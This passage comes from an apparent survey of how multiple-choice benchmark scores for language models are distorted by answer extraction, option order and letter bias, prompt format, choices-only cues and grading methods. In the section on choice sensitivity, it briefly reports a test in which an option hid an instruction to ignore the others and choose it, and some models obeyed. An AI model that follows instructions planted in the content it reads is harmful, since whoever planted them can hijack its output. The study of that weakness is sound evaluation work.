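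Tools that extract answers from replies also make errors, and these tend to raise scores. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option but whose last line names another, and 1,000 that endorse several options. Human readers in their study had marked replies like these as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder model marked 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second that way.

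The practical harm is smaller than those figures suggest, since only 23 of the 1,000 natural replies contained conflicting answers. A reply with bad reasoning but a clear last line also arguably does have an answer, because an examiner marking a paper would take the letter.

A more worrying error is that a reader can answer the question itself instead of extracting the model's answer. Molfese and colleagues wrote replies stating that one of the listed options was correct, but not which one. On MMLU questions, the larger xFinder model still assigned an option to up to 58.9% of these replies, and 68.2% of those assignments were correct. The smaller model also assigned options, but its accuracy was about chance. A reader's own knowledge can therefore raise the score of the model under test, most of all when that model's replies are vague.

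### Reasoning first or a fixed form

Evaluators could avoid most extraction errors by requiring the model to answer with only a letter, but then the model can't reason in writing before it chooses. The eight models in the study by Molfese and colleagues scored 1.7 points higher on MMLU overall when they could reply freely, and 2.5 points higher on science and mathematics. The format made little difference in the humanities, where most questions test recall.

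Poor extraction can hide this benefit or make it look like a loss. Llama 2 7B scored 43.1% with the fixed form. When it reasoned first, it scored 37.7% if pattern matching extracted the answers and 43.7% if xFinder did. In the tests by Jo and colleagues, Qwen3 32B scored 78.4% on MMLU when it answered by letter without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 82.1% under the best pattern and 87.1% when asked again for its answer, so even the best pattern missed more than half of the gain.

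Asking for an elaborate format can also lower accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to put their reasoning and answer into formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Using software to block every token outside the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. On GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from noise. For three recent commercial models, the request alone did not lower accuracy on average.

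Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking tokens is harmless when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let $R$ be the reasoning the model has already written and $a^*$ the correct answer. If the constraint allows $a^*$, then

$$P_{\text{constrained}}(a^* \mid q, R) = \frac{P(a^* \mid q, R)}{Z}, \qquad 0 < Z \le 1$$

where $Z$ multiplies together, for each token of $a^*$, the total probability of the tokens that the constraint permits at that point. Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't lower the probability of the right answer.

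When the answer is a single letter, $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted letters, or PMA. If the permitted letters have a total probability of 0.8 and the right one has 0.4, the constraint raises the right one to 0.5. It raises the wrong letters by the same factor, so the most probable letter stays the same, but it ensures that every reply contains a letter that software can read.

The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't apply to a constraint that changes the reasoning or forces the model to give a letter before reasoning. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, whose models had to reason inside the required format. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the format of the final answer is a simple remedy compatible with both studies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, and *Capacity, Not Format*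 (2026) reports the same recovery on mathematical tasks with several ways of requesting structured output.

The choice of letter token also matters less when the model reasons before answering. In *Mind the Gap*, tokenizing the space together with the letter raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 2.5 points when the model answered immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the gain was 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

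## How do the order, labels and layout of the options move the score?

Shuffling a question's options often changes a model's answer, even though the question's meaning stays the same. One cause is selection bias, a model's tendency to choose certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. To measure it, researchers change the order of the options without changing their wording, then run the model again. They record how much accuracy changes and on how many questions the model switches to a different option.

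In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Llama 30B chose A on 34.6% of them and D on 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, on 32.3%. They then moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in percent, with no worked examples in the prompt.

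| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 30B by 14 points with the options in their original order but fell behind it when every correct answer was moved to A. No real test puts all its answers at one letter, so this is an extreme case.

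### When a preference for A costs points

If a test's right answers are spread evenly across the positions, a preference for one position doesn't change the expected score as long as it only affects questions the model knows nothing about. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks A on the other 40. On average it gets 10 of those 40 right and scores 70%, the same as if it had guessed at random on them. It would score 100% if every right answer were at A and 60% if every one were at D.

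Some tests don't spread the right answers evenly across positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models asked to write multiple-choice questions rarely put the right answer at D. A test written this way would favour any model that also avoids D when answering.

Even on a balanced test, a model's preference for one letter can override its partial knowledge. Suppose that in the earlier bread-dough question, a model would give yeast a probability of 0.45, heat 0.30, boiling water 0.15 and salt 0.10 on content alone, but also favours the letter A by two to one over each other letter. Multiplying each option's probability by the weight of its letter and rescaling gives the letter probabilities below. The four rows are rotations of the same list, so each option appears once at each letter.

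| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, water, yeast, salt | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.08 | heat |
| salt, heat, water, yeast | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 | yeast |
| yeast, salt, heat, water | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | yeast |
| water, yeast, salt, heat | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.26 | yeast |

The model gets the question wrong in one order out of four, although yeast has the highest content probability in all of them. The same preference sometimes produces a correct answer on questions where the runner-up is right. If the content probabilities are accurate, the leading option is right on 45% of such questions and the runner-up on 30%, so the preference lowers the score by a quarter of the 15-point difference, or just under 4 points.

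Real models show the same pattern. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for selection bias, accuracy usually rose. Their lower-compute correction, described below, mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence.

### A letter or a place in the list?

In an ordinary list A is also the first option, so a model that prefers A could be favoring the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues calculated accuracy for questions with the right answer at each of A, B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU was 5.5 points. Scrambling the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, left it at 5.1. Removing the labels and asking for the text of the chosen option reduced it to 1.0, with almost no change in accuracy. Replacing the letters with numbers reduced it only to 3.8.

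They concluded that the preference is mainly for letters. The evidence is good for GPT-3.5 Turbo but mixed for other models. Removing the labels left a pronounced bias in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, and slightly increased the bias in Llama 2 70B on MMLU. Removing the labels also changes how the model has to answer, which could account for part of the effect.

Position seems to matter more in very long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates and found that their choices clustered near the start of the list. The pattern was similar when the numbering ran backwards, so the order of the candidates caused it, not their labels.

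### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

The correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed, called PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is a product of two parts, as in the bread-dough table:

$$P(\ell \mid q, \pi) = \frac{P_{\text{prior}}(\ell)\; P_{\text{content}}(o_{\pi(\ell)} \mid q)}{Z_\pi}$$

Here $\ell$ is a letter, $\pi$ is an order of the options, $o_{\pi(\ell)}$ is the option at that letter, and $Z_\pi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior is the model's preference for the letter before the content counts. To find it, take logarithms and average over the $n$ rotations. Every option appears at every letter once, so the content terms have the same average for each letter and drop out:

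$$P_{\text{prior}}(\ell) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\pi} \log P(\ell \mid q, \pi)\right)$$

For the bread-dough table, this gives 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters, which is the two-to-one preference built into the example. Dividing the first row by these numbers gives 1.15 for heat and 1.73 for yeast, so the model's choice changes to yeast, the correct answer.

PriDe runs all the rotations on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, averages the priors and divides the average out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. It doesn't need the answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe takes 1.15 times as many runs as the usual test. Averaging each option's probability over the rotations of every question takes 4 times as many runs, and averaging over every possible order takes 24 times as many. With ten options, averaging over rotations takes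 10 times as many runs and averaging over every order takes more than 3.6 million times as many.

The saving depends on the preference being similar across questions. Priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe also needs the letter probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not return them, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers as a substitute.

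### How often do answers change?

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023), an early study, reported much larger effects. On a set of three-option logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the usual order, 97.3% in the most favourable orders and 84.2% in the least favourable. InstructGPT, an older model, scored anywhere from 24.6% to 98.7% depending on the order.

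These ranges are wide partly because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the orders knowing the right answers. Three options can be arranged in six orders, and a model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once on 91% of questions and right every time on almost none, so guessing alone can produce a wide range. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that answers change when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and their position decides which one it picks.

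Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often answers change from where they land. Their flip rate $F$ is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the rotations. If the model sticks to one option, its answers fall once on each letter, so only the questions that flip can make the letter counts uneven. With $K$ options, and with $g(\ell)$ as the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter $\ell$, the share of all answers on that letter is

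$$f(\ell) = \frac{1 - F}{K} + F\,g(\ell)$$

So the standard deviation of $f$ across letters is $F$ times the standard deviation of $g$, which they call the positional skew. The invented model that picks A on 40 unknown questions flips on all 40 and has the largest possible skew. A blind guesser would flip on nearly as many, but with almost no skew. Both score 70% on a balanced test, and the guesser would look unbiased in a count of the letters each one chose.

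Across 41 open models and 12 tests, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, which fits the earlier suggestion about uncertainty. Dividing out the prior reduced the skew but removed almost no flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but in some of those cases the model chose the same wrong option both times.

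### Is the bias still there in newer models?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU using newer models with extended reasoning turned off. The table gives the gap in points between each model's highest and lowest scores as the right answer moves from letter to letter.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning, five examples |
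|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the trend is weak for direct answers, where Qwen3 235B has almost twice the gap of Qwen3 8B. Written reasoning has a clearer effect. Without examples, it reduced the gap for four of the six models in the table. The other two already had small gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. Li and colleagues also found less bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when its extended reasoning mode was on.

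Reasoning helped less outside English. On translated questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Qwen3 32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English.

### Worked examples that give away the letter

Five examples raised the smallest model's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can add their own bias if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

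*ABCD* tested how strongly models follow a pattern in the letters of the correct answers. Its NonsenseQA test has 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them randomly marked correct. Knowledge doesn't help, so accuracy should be about 25%. Each prompt included five worked examples, and when the researchers moved all the correct test answers to one letter, they did the same in the examples. In this setup, GPT-OSS 20B averaged 95.4%, Qwen3 14B 81.1% and Gemma 3 27B 44.4%. GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning.

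Such a strong pattern is rare in ordinary tests, but it also raises scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 84.8% when the examples' answers moved with the test answers and 74.1% when only the test answers moved. For Qwen3 14B, the two figures were 86.3% and 83.6%.

*ABCD* proposes replacing the letters with dashes, having the model write out its chosen option and matching that text to the most similar option on the list. This lowered GPT-OSS's score on NonsenseQA to 54.0% and Gemma's to 26.8%. On CommonsenseQA with unchanged examples, the median gap between a model's best and worst runs fell from 4.8 to 3.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, scores varied about as much as before. The method isn't designed to correct a preference for position, and it can lower accuracy. Phi-4 averaged 82.4% on CommonsenseQA with letters and 78.4% with dashes.

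### Brackets, commas and line breaks

Averaging over orders can't remove effects that are the same in every order, such as those of the labels and punctuation. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, measured these effects on questions about images. They combined four sets of labels, four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating the options, for 48 formats. They asked every question with its options in all rotations, so option order could not explain the differences between formats.

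On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge test, one model's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two formats, enough to move it from second-last to first among seven models. One format labelled the options with lowercase letters in brackets and put them on separate lines. The other labelled them with capitals and full stops and separated them with commas.

Some of the largest drops came from how tokenizers handle option labels. Given "(A)", some tokenizers join the opening bracket and the letter into one token, so the plain token "A" never appears in the prompt. Formats that caused this merging lowered average accuracy by 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL, but raised it by 0.9 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least. MMMU, a widely used image benchmark, labels its options in the "(A)" style.

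Newer models' scores also varied, but much less. On a visual search test, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format, and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%. The mini model scored higher in all 48 formats.

### Typos, padding and changed rankings

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the rest of the prompt in ways that should not change the answer. They added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, line breaks and extra sentences, or paraphrased the question. Janeiro and colleagues quote a maximum loss of 12% from this work, but the figure in the October 2026 revision is about 21%. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, to the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

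| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding is the clearest case of a format effect because it only adds characters, such as quotation marks or line breaks, around the prompt. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points but the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Typos lowered every model's score by several points, although they arguably make a question harder to read as well as changing its format. Each figure is for the worst alteration of its kind, so a typical one would lower scores less.

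A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models with almost equal scores. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the rankings most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 between the original and altered prompts when no worked examples were given. Writing out reasoning helped little against altered wording. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by typos, deleted words and extra spaces from 2.8 points to 2.4.

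## When does multiple choice overstate knowledge?

A model given four options, one of them correct, can answer some questions it could not have answered without them. It can guess, rule out weak options, test each option against the question, or pick the option that looks most like a right answer. These strategies raise scores, and they can occur on the same test as the synonym, lettering and extraction problems that lower scores.

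### What the correction for guessing assumes

With four options, the standard correction for chance amounts to subtracting a third of the wrong answers from the right ones, because a blind guesser gets, on average, three questions wrong for every one it gets right. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. The table shows four invented models that each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions and differ only in what they do with the other 60.

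| On the 60 questions it can't answer, the model | Expected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| guesses blindly | 55 | 40 |
| rules out two options on 30 and guesses blindly on 30 | 62.5 | 50 |
| rules out two options on all 60 | 70 | 60 |
| believes a wrong option on 30 and guesses blindly on 30 | 47.5 | 30 |

The correction is exact only for the first model. The corrected score is too high when a model can eliminate some wrong options, and too low when it holds false beliefs. On questions where it holds false beliefs, the model does worse than guessing, but the correction still subtracts points for lucky guesses it didn't make.

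Whether a score earned by elimination overstates knowledge depends on what the score is used for. Ruling out two of four drugs takes some knowledge of the disease, but a model that can only do that can't name the right drug for someone who asks.

Working backwards from the options is harder to detect. Suppose a question asks which whole number solves $x^3 + x = 30$ and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that can't solve the equation can still try each number and find that 3 works. It gets such questions right every time, so correcting for lucky guesses barely changes its score.

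### Answering without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the answer options without the question. Each prompt listed the lettered options followed by "Answer:", after 5 to 25 worked examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, this choices-only accuracy was significantly higher than the accuracy from always picking the most common correct letter. Llama 2 had the largest lead, 33 points, on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

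HellaSwag is easy to exploit because its machine-written wrong endings may differ in style from the right ones, which people wrote. Length can also be a cue. Picking the longest option beats random guessing on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these scores, one of which was that the models had memorised the answer key. They kept the question but made the options useless by putting the right answer's text at all four letters, leaving the letters blank or deleting the list. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and accuracy rose above the baseline just once, by very little. This is good evidence against memorised letters but weaker evidence against memorised wording, since a model that had memorised the right answer's text could still recognise it in a choices-only prompt.

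Another possibility was that some options look right on their own. The models saw one option at a time, still without the question, and judged it true or false. To compare these judgements with ordinary four-way accuracy, Balepur and colleagues let $T$ be the set of options a model called true and $a^*$ the right answer, and scored each question as

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ 0 & \text{if } T \text{ is not empty and } a^* \notin T \\ 1/|T| & \text{if } a^* \in T \end{cases}$$

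The rule treats the model as guessing among the options it hasn't ruled out. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they saw options one at a time under this rule than when they saw all four together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. For example, one even number among three odd ones might stand out. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2 did better when they saw options one at a time.

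The last explanation was that models infer the missing question from the options. When a model first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it, accuracy was about the same as with the choices-only prompt. Balepur and colleagues read the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had reached the right answer through a question that one of the options did answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a science question from its options takes some knowledge of science, so shortcuts don't fully explain choices-only accuracy.

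### How much information the options contain

Training a model to exploit the options gives much higher figures. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out questions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Chance | Choices-only accuracy after training |
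|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag, a filtered HellaSwag | 25 | 93 |

Choices-only accuracy is slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro adds wrong options, written by GPT-4 Turbo, that should make guessing much less useful. Chizhov and colleagues built GoldenSwag to remove HellaSwag's flaws. Without the question, prompted models do score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher.

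These figures show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may use much less of it. Without training, Qwen3 4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may also not need the cues.

Replacing chance with choices-only accuracy in the correction for guessing gives a rough estimate of the possible inflation. A score of 80% on MMLU-Pro becomes 78% after the usual correction and 66% after this one. The 66% figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the model exploits the options as well as a classifier trained only for that purpose.

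### Choice sensitivity

In a normal test, the model sees the question and the options, and both affect its choice. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, separate the two influences by scoring every option twice, once with the full prompt and once with the question deleted:

$$S(q, C, a) = S_{\text{options}}(C, a) + S_{\text{question}}(q, C, a)$$

Here $C$ is whatever the prompt contains about the options, $S$ is usually the log-probability of option $a$, and $S_{\text{options}}$ is the score without the question. The rest of $S$ is the question's contribution. Cho and colleagues then compare the two top-scoring options. If more of the winner's lead comes from $S_{\text{options}}$ than from the question's contribution, they call the choice "choice sensitive". A model's choice sensitivity is the share of questions on which this happens.

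Choice sensitivity in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, measured on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, was about 50 to 60% with cloze scoring and 20 to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Neither length normalisation nor more worked examples reduced it. Instruction-tuned models had lower choice sensitivity than their base versions in all but one comparison.

These percentages can include choices that the question part alone would have selected, so they are not the share of answers a model gets without understanding the question. For example, if an option leads by 5 units of log-probability, 3 from the options part and 2 from the question part, the choice counts as choice sensitive even though the question part would have been enough to select it.

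To isolate the question's influence, Cho and colleagues propose a rule called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

$$\text{NPSQ}(q, C, a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q, C) - \log P(a \mid C)}{-\log P(a \mid C)}$$

The numerator is how much the question raises the option's log-probability. It resembles the mutual-information correction of Holtzman and colleagues, except that it uses the prompt without its question instead of the neutral stub. The denominator is the largest possible rise, since a log-probability can't go above zero. An option scores 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if the question makes that option certain.

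The division in NPSQ weakens the correction for unusual wording. In the invented bath example, the question raised the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.02 and of "puddle" from 0.0001 to 0.05. The mutual-information score favoured "whirlpool bath" by four to one. If the stub probabilities stand in for $P(a \mid C)$, NPSQ gives "whirlpool bath" 0.66 and "puddle" 0.67, so the wrong answer scores slightly higher. "Bathtub" would score 0.86, so NPSQ also scores synonyms differently.

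NPSQ largely prevents a model from choosing an option merely because it is a common string. Cho and colleagues give the example of a man taking a loaf out of the oven, with "Hello, everyone." as one possible ending. When they replaced one wrong ending in each HellaSwag question with this greeting, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose it 93% of the time under raw cloze scoring, and accuracy fell by 54 points. Under NPSQ, the model almost never chose it.

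The test with lettered options used a different trap, an option containing an instruction to ignore the others and choose it. On MMLU, 27% of choices moved to that option under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ. This tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in an option, which is a different weakness from relying on surface features.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's result on MMLU is the most useful for showing the direction of the bias. The table regroups the counts that Cho and colleagues report, as percentages.

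| Format | Choices driven mainly by the question | Accuracy on those | Choices driven mainly by the options | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 48.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 31.5 |
| Letters | 76.4 | 70.4 | 23.6 | 59.6 |

In cloze scoring, the choices driven by the options were right only slightly more often than guesses, so the options' influence lowered the model's score. With letters, such choices were right 60% of the time, and the influence raised the score slightly. NPSQ therefore gave higher accuracy than ordinary scoring in the cloze format and slightly lower accuracy with letters, for the same model and questions.

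### The same questions with and without options

A more direct test is to delete the options and see whether the model can still answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with 220 questions and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the percentage of correct or safe answers.

| Test | Questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
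| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| BBQ, social bias | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Resisting the user's opinion | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

Gringras originally reported a BBQ figure of 83.0% with options, and that number still appears in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study. The revised study gives 94.3%. The figure without options is still 99.2%, so the gap has shrunk from about 16 points to about 5.

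All five models scored 7 to 11 points lower on MMLU without the answer options. Some of that loss has nothing to do with knowledge. Three of the 50 questions referred to the missing options, and excluding those questions cut the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the simpler of the study's two set-ups. Some other failures were replies that asked for missing information.

Changing the format also changed the grading. Software checked the letters, while a language model graded the free answers. Gringras argues in his post that lenient grading can't explain the rises on the safety tests, because a lenient grader would have raised the MMLU and AI-facts scores too. But each test had its own grading instructions, so a grader could be lenient about bias and strict about facts, a possibility noted in the revised study. The AI-facts test also has only ten questions, far too few to settle the matter, and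 the 95% interval for its gap runs from −16 to +15 points.

The safety results show that removing the options can raise or lower a score, but they don't measure knowledge in the same sense as MMLU. If a model agrees with a user's politics when the agreeable answer is listed, but not when it has to write its own answer, its knowledge is the same in both formats.

### Calculations with and without options

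Questions with numerical answers can be graded without a model. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 atmospheric-science problems from an existing multiple-choice benchmark. In one condition, the model saw four options and gave a letter. In the other, it saw no options and wrote a program to compute the answer, which had to be within 5% of the reference. The table shows percentage accuracy, with a 20% tolerance in the last column.

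| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 21.9 |

Even after the correction for guessing and with the looser tolerance, showing the options raised scores by between 20 and 38 points, so near misses and luck explain little of the gap.

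Faulty answer keys explain more of the gap between option accuracy and computed accuracy. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates that generated the problems. Removing those templates raised computed accuracy by 6 to 18 points but option accuracy by only 2 to 6. When the key is wrong, a correct calculation counts as an error, but a model given four options can often still pick the one marked correct. The remaining gap was 12 to 27 points. This is a better estimate of what the options add than the 12 to 39 points in the study's summary, because the upper end of that range includes the defective keys.

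In their replies, models often computed the same badly wrong value with and without options, but the options helped because the models then picked the nearest one. In some replies they even noted that the computed value was not on the list. The correction for guessing can't remove the points gained this way, because the model isn't guessing blindly. It may well have used the right method and made a slip, in which case it gets credit for partial knowledge when graded on the letter but not when graded on the computed answer. On problems with several parts, one letter could also earn full credit when the program got one of the parts wrong.

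A model that codes badly will lose points because it has to write a program. This probably matters little for capable models, whose scores with code and with prose reasoning were within about 3 points of each other on a separate set of 436 problems without options. For the weakest models in the table, the gap is better read as an upper limit on how much multiple choice overstates their knowledge.

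### Grading free answers against a reference

Most subjects' questions don't have numerical answers, so removing the options requires another way to grade them. Chandak and colleagues argue for answer matching. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

They first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which software can reliably check free-form answers. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the software's results using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

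| Method, applied to Qwen2.5 7B | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

A very small model with the reference answer did far better than a very large one without it. Comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result differed from the software's, the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but agreement was much lower because the method credited different questions.

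Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions. Recent models, used as graders, agreed with these people about as well as the people agreed with each other. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that still made sense without options, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across models. The best model scored 60%, and several models changed rank. Testing without options cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options.

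The agreement figures are strong evidence that models can match answers to a reference, but weaker evidence that matching tests knowledge better than multiple choice does. The human graders also compared answers with the reference, so a wrong reference would have misled both them and the models. Multiple choice scored poorly partly because it was judged against performance on free answers, which is a different task. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures multiple-choice performance.

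Answer matching also needs questions that have one right answer and make sense without the options. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. A test of history or law might lose much more. Chandak and colleagues also did not test answers designed to fool the grader, such as vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under a language-model grader.

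Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, graded free answers by a majority vote of three models, which matched human labels about 95% of the time on a sample of 200 responses. A 5% error rate is small next to a 20-point gap between formats but large next to the gap between two leading models. Errors matter most if they tend to go in one direction. When Chandak and colleagues used strong models as judges without a reference answer, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as right.

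### Gains and losses in one score

Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 benchmark questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. GLM4 9B got only 12% of its test questions right in all four forms, and it often answered a question correctly in one form but not in another. Further training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and hardly changed how many questions the model got right in all four forms.

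Overall accuracy hides most of this movement. Let $G$ be the share of questions a model gets right only with options, and $L$ the share it gets right only without them. Questions with the same result in both formats cancel, which leaves

$$\text{accuracy with options} - \text{accuracy without options} = G - L$$

In Gringras's simpler set-up, five models answered 50 MMLU questions with and without options, giving 250 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 8.8 points higher with options, a net difference of 22 pairs. Gringras examined 32 pairs in which the answer was right only with options, so at least 10 others must have been right only without them. The net difference doesn't show how many answers changed, since 22 gains and no losses would produce the same gap as 80 gains and 58 losses.

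Counting the pairs is better than comparing two totals, but it still doesn't measure the size of any one effect. Some of the 32 were presumably lucky guesses, and some were questions that made no sense without their options. Some of those that went the other way may be grading errors. A gap of zero between the two formats would be just as hard to interpret, because the options could have made no difference or helped on as many questions as they hurt.

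## Which models and which questions are affected most?

The same change of format can lower one model's score by 50 points and barely affect another's. Much of the difference depends on whether the model has learned to answer with a letter, and on whether the question reads like an unfinished sentence or an exam question.

### When do models learn to answer by letter?

Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models by letter and by cloze, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy for six of them, in percent. Chance is about 25% on all three tests.

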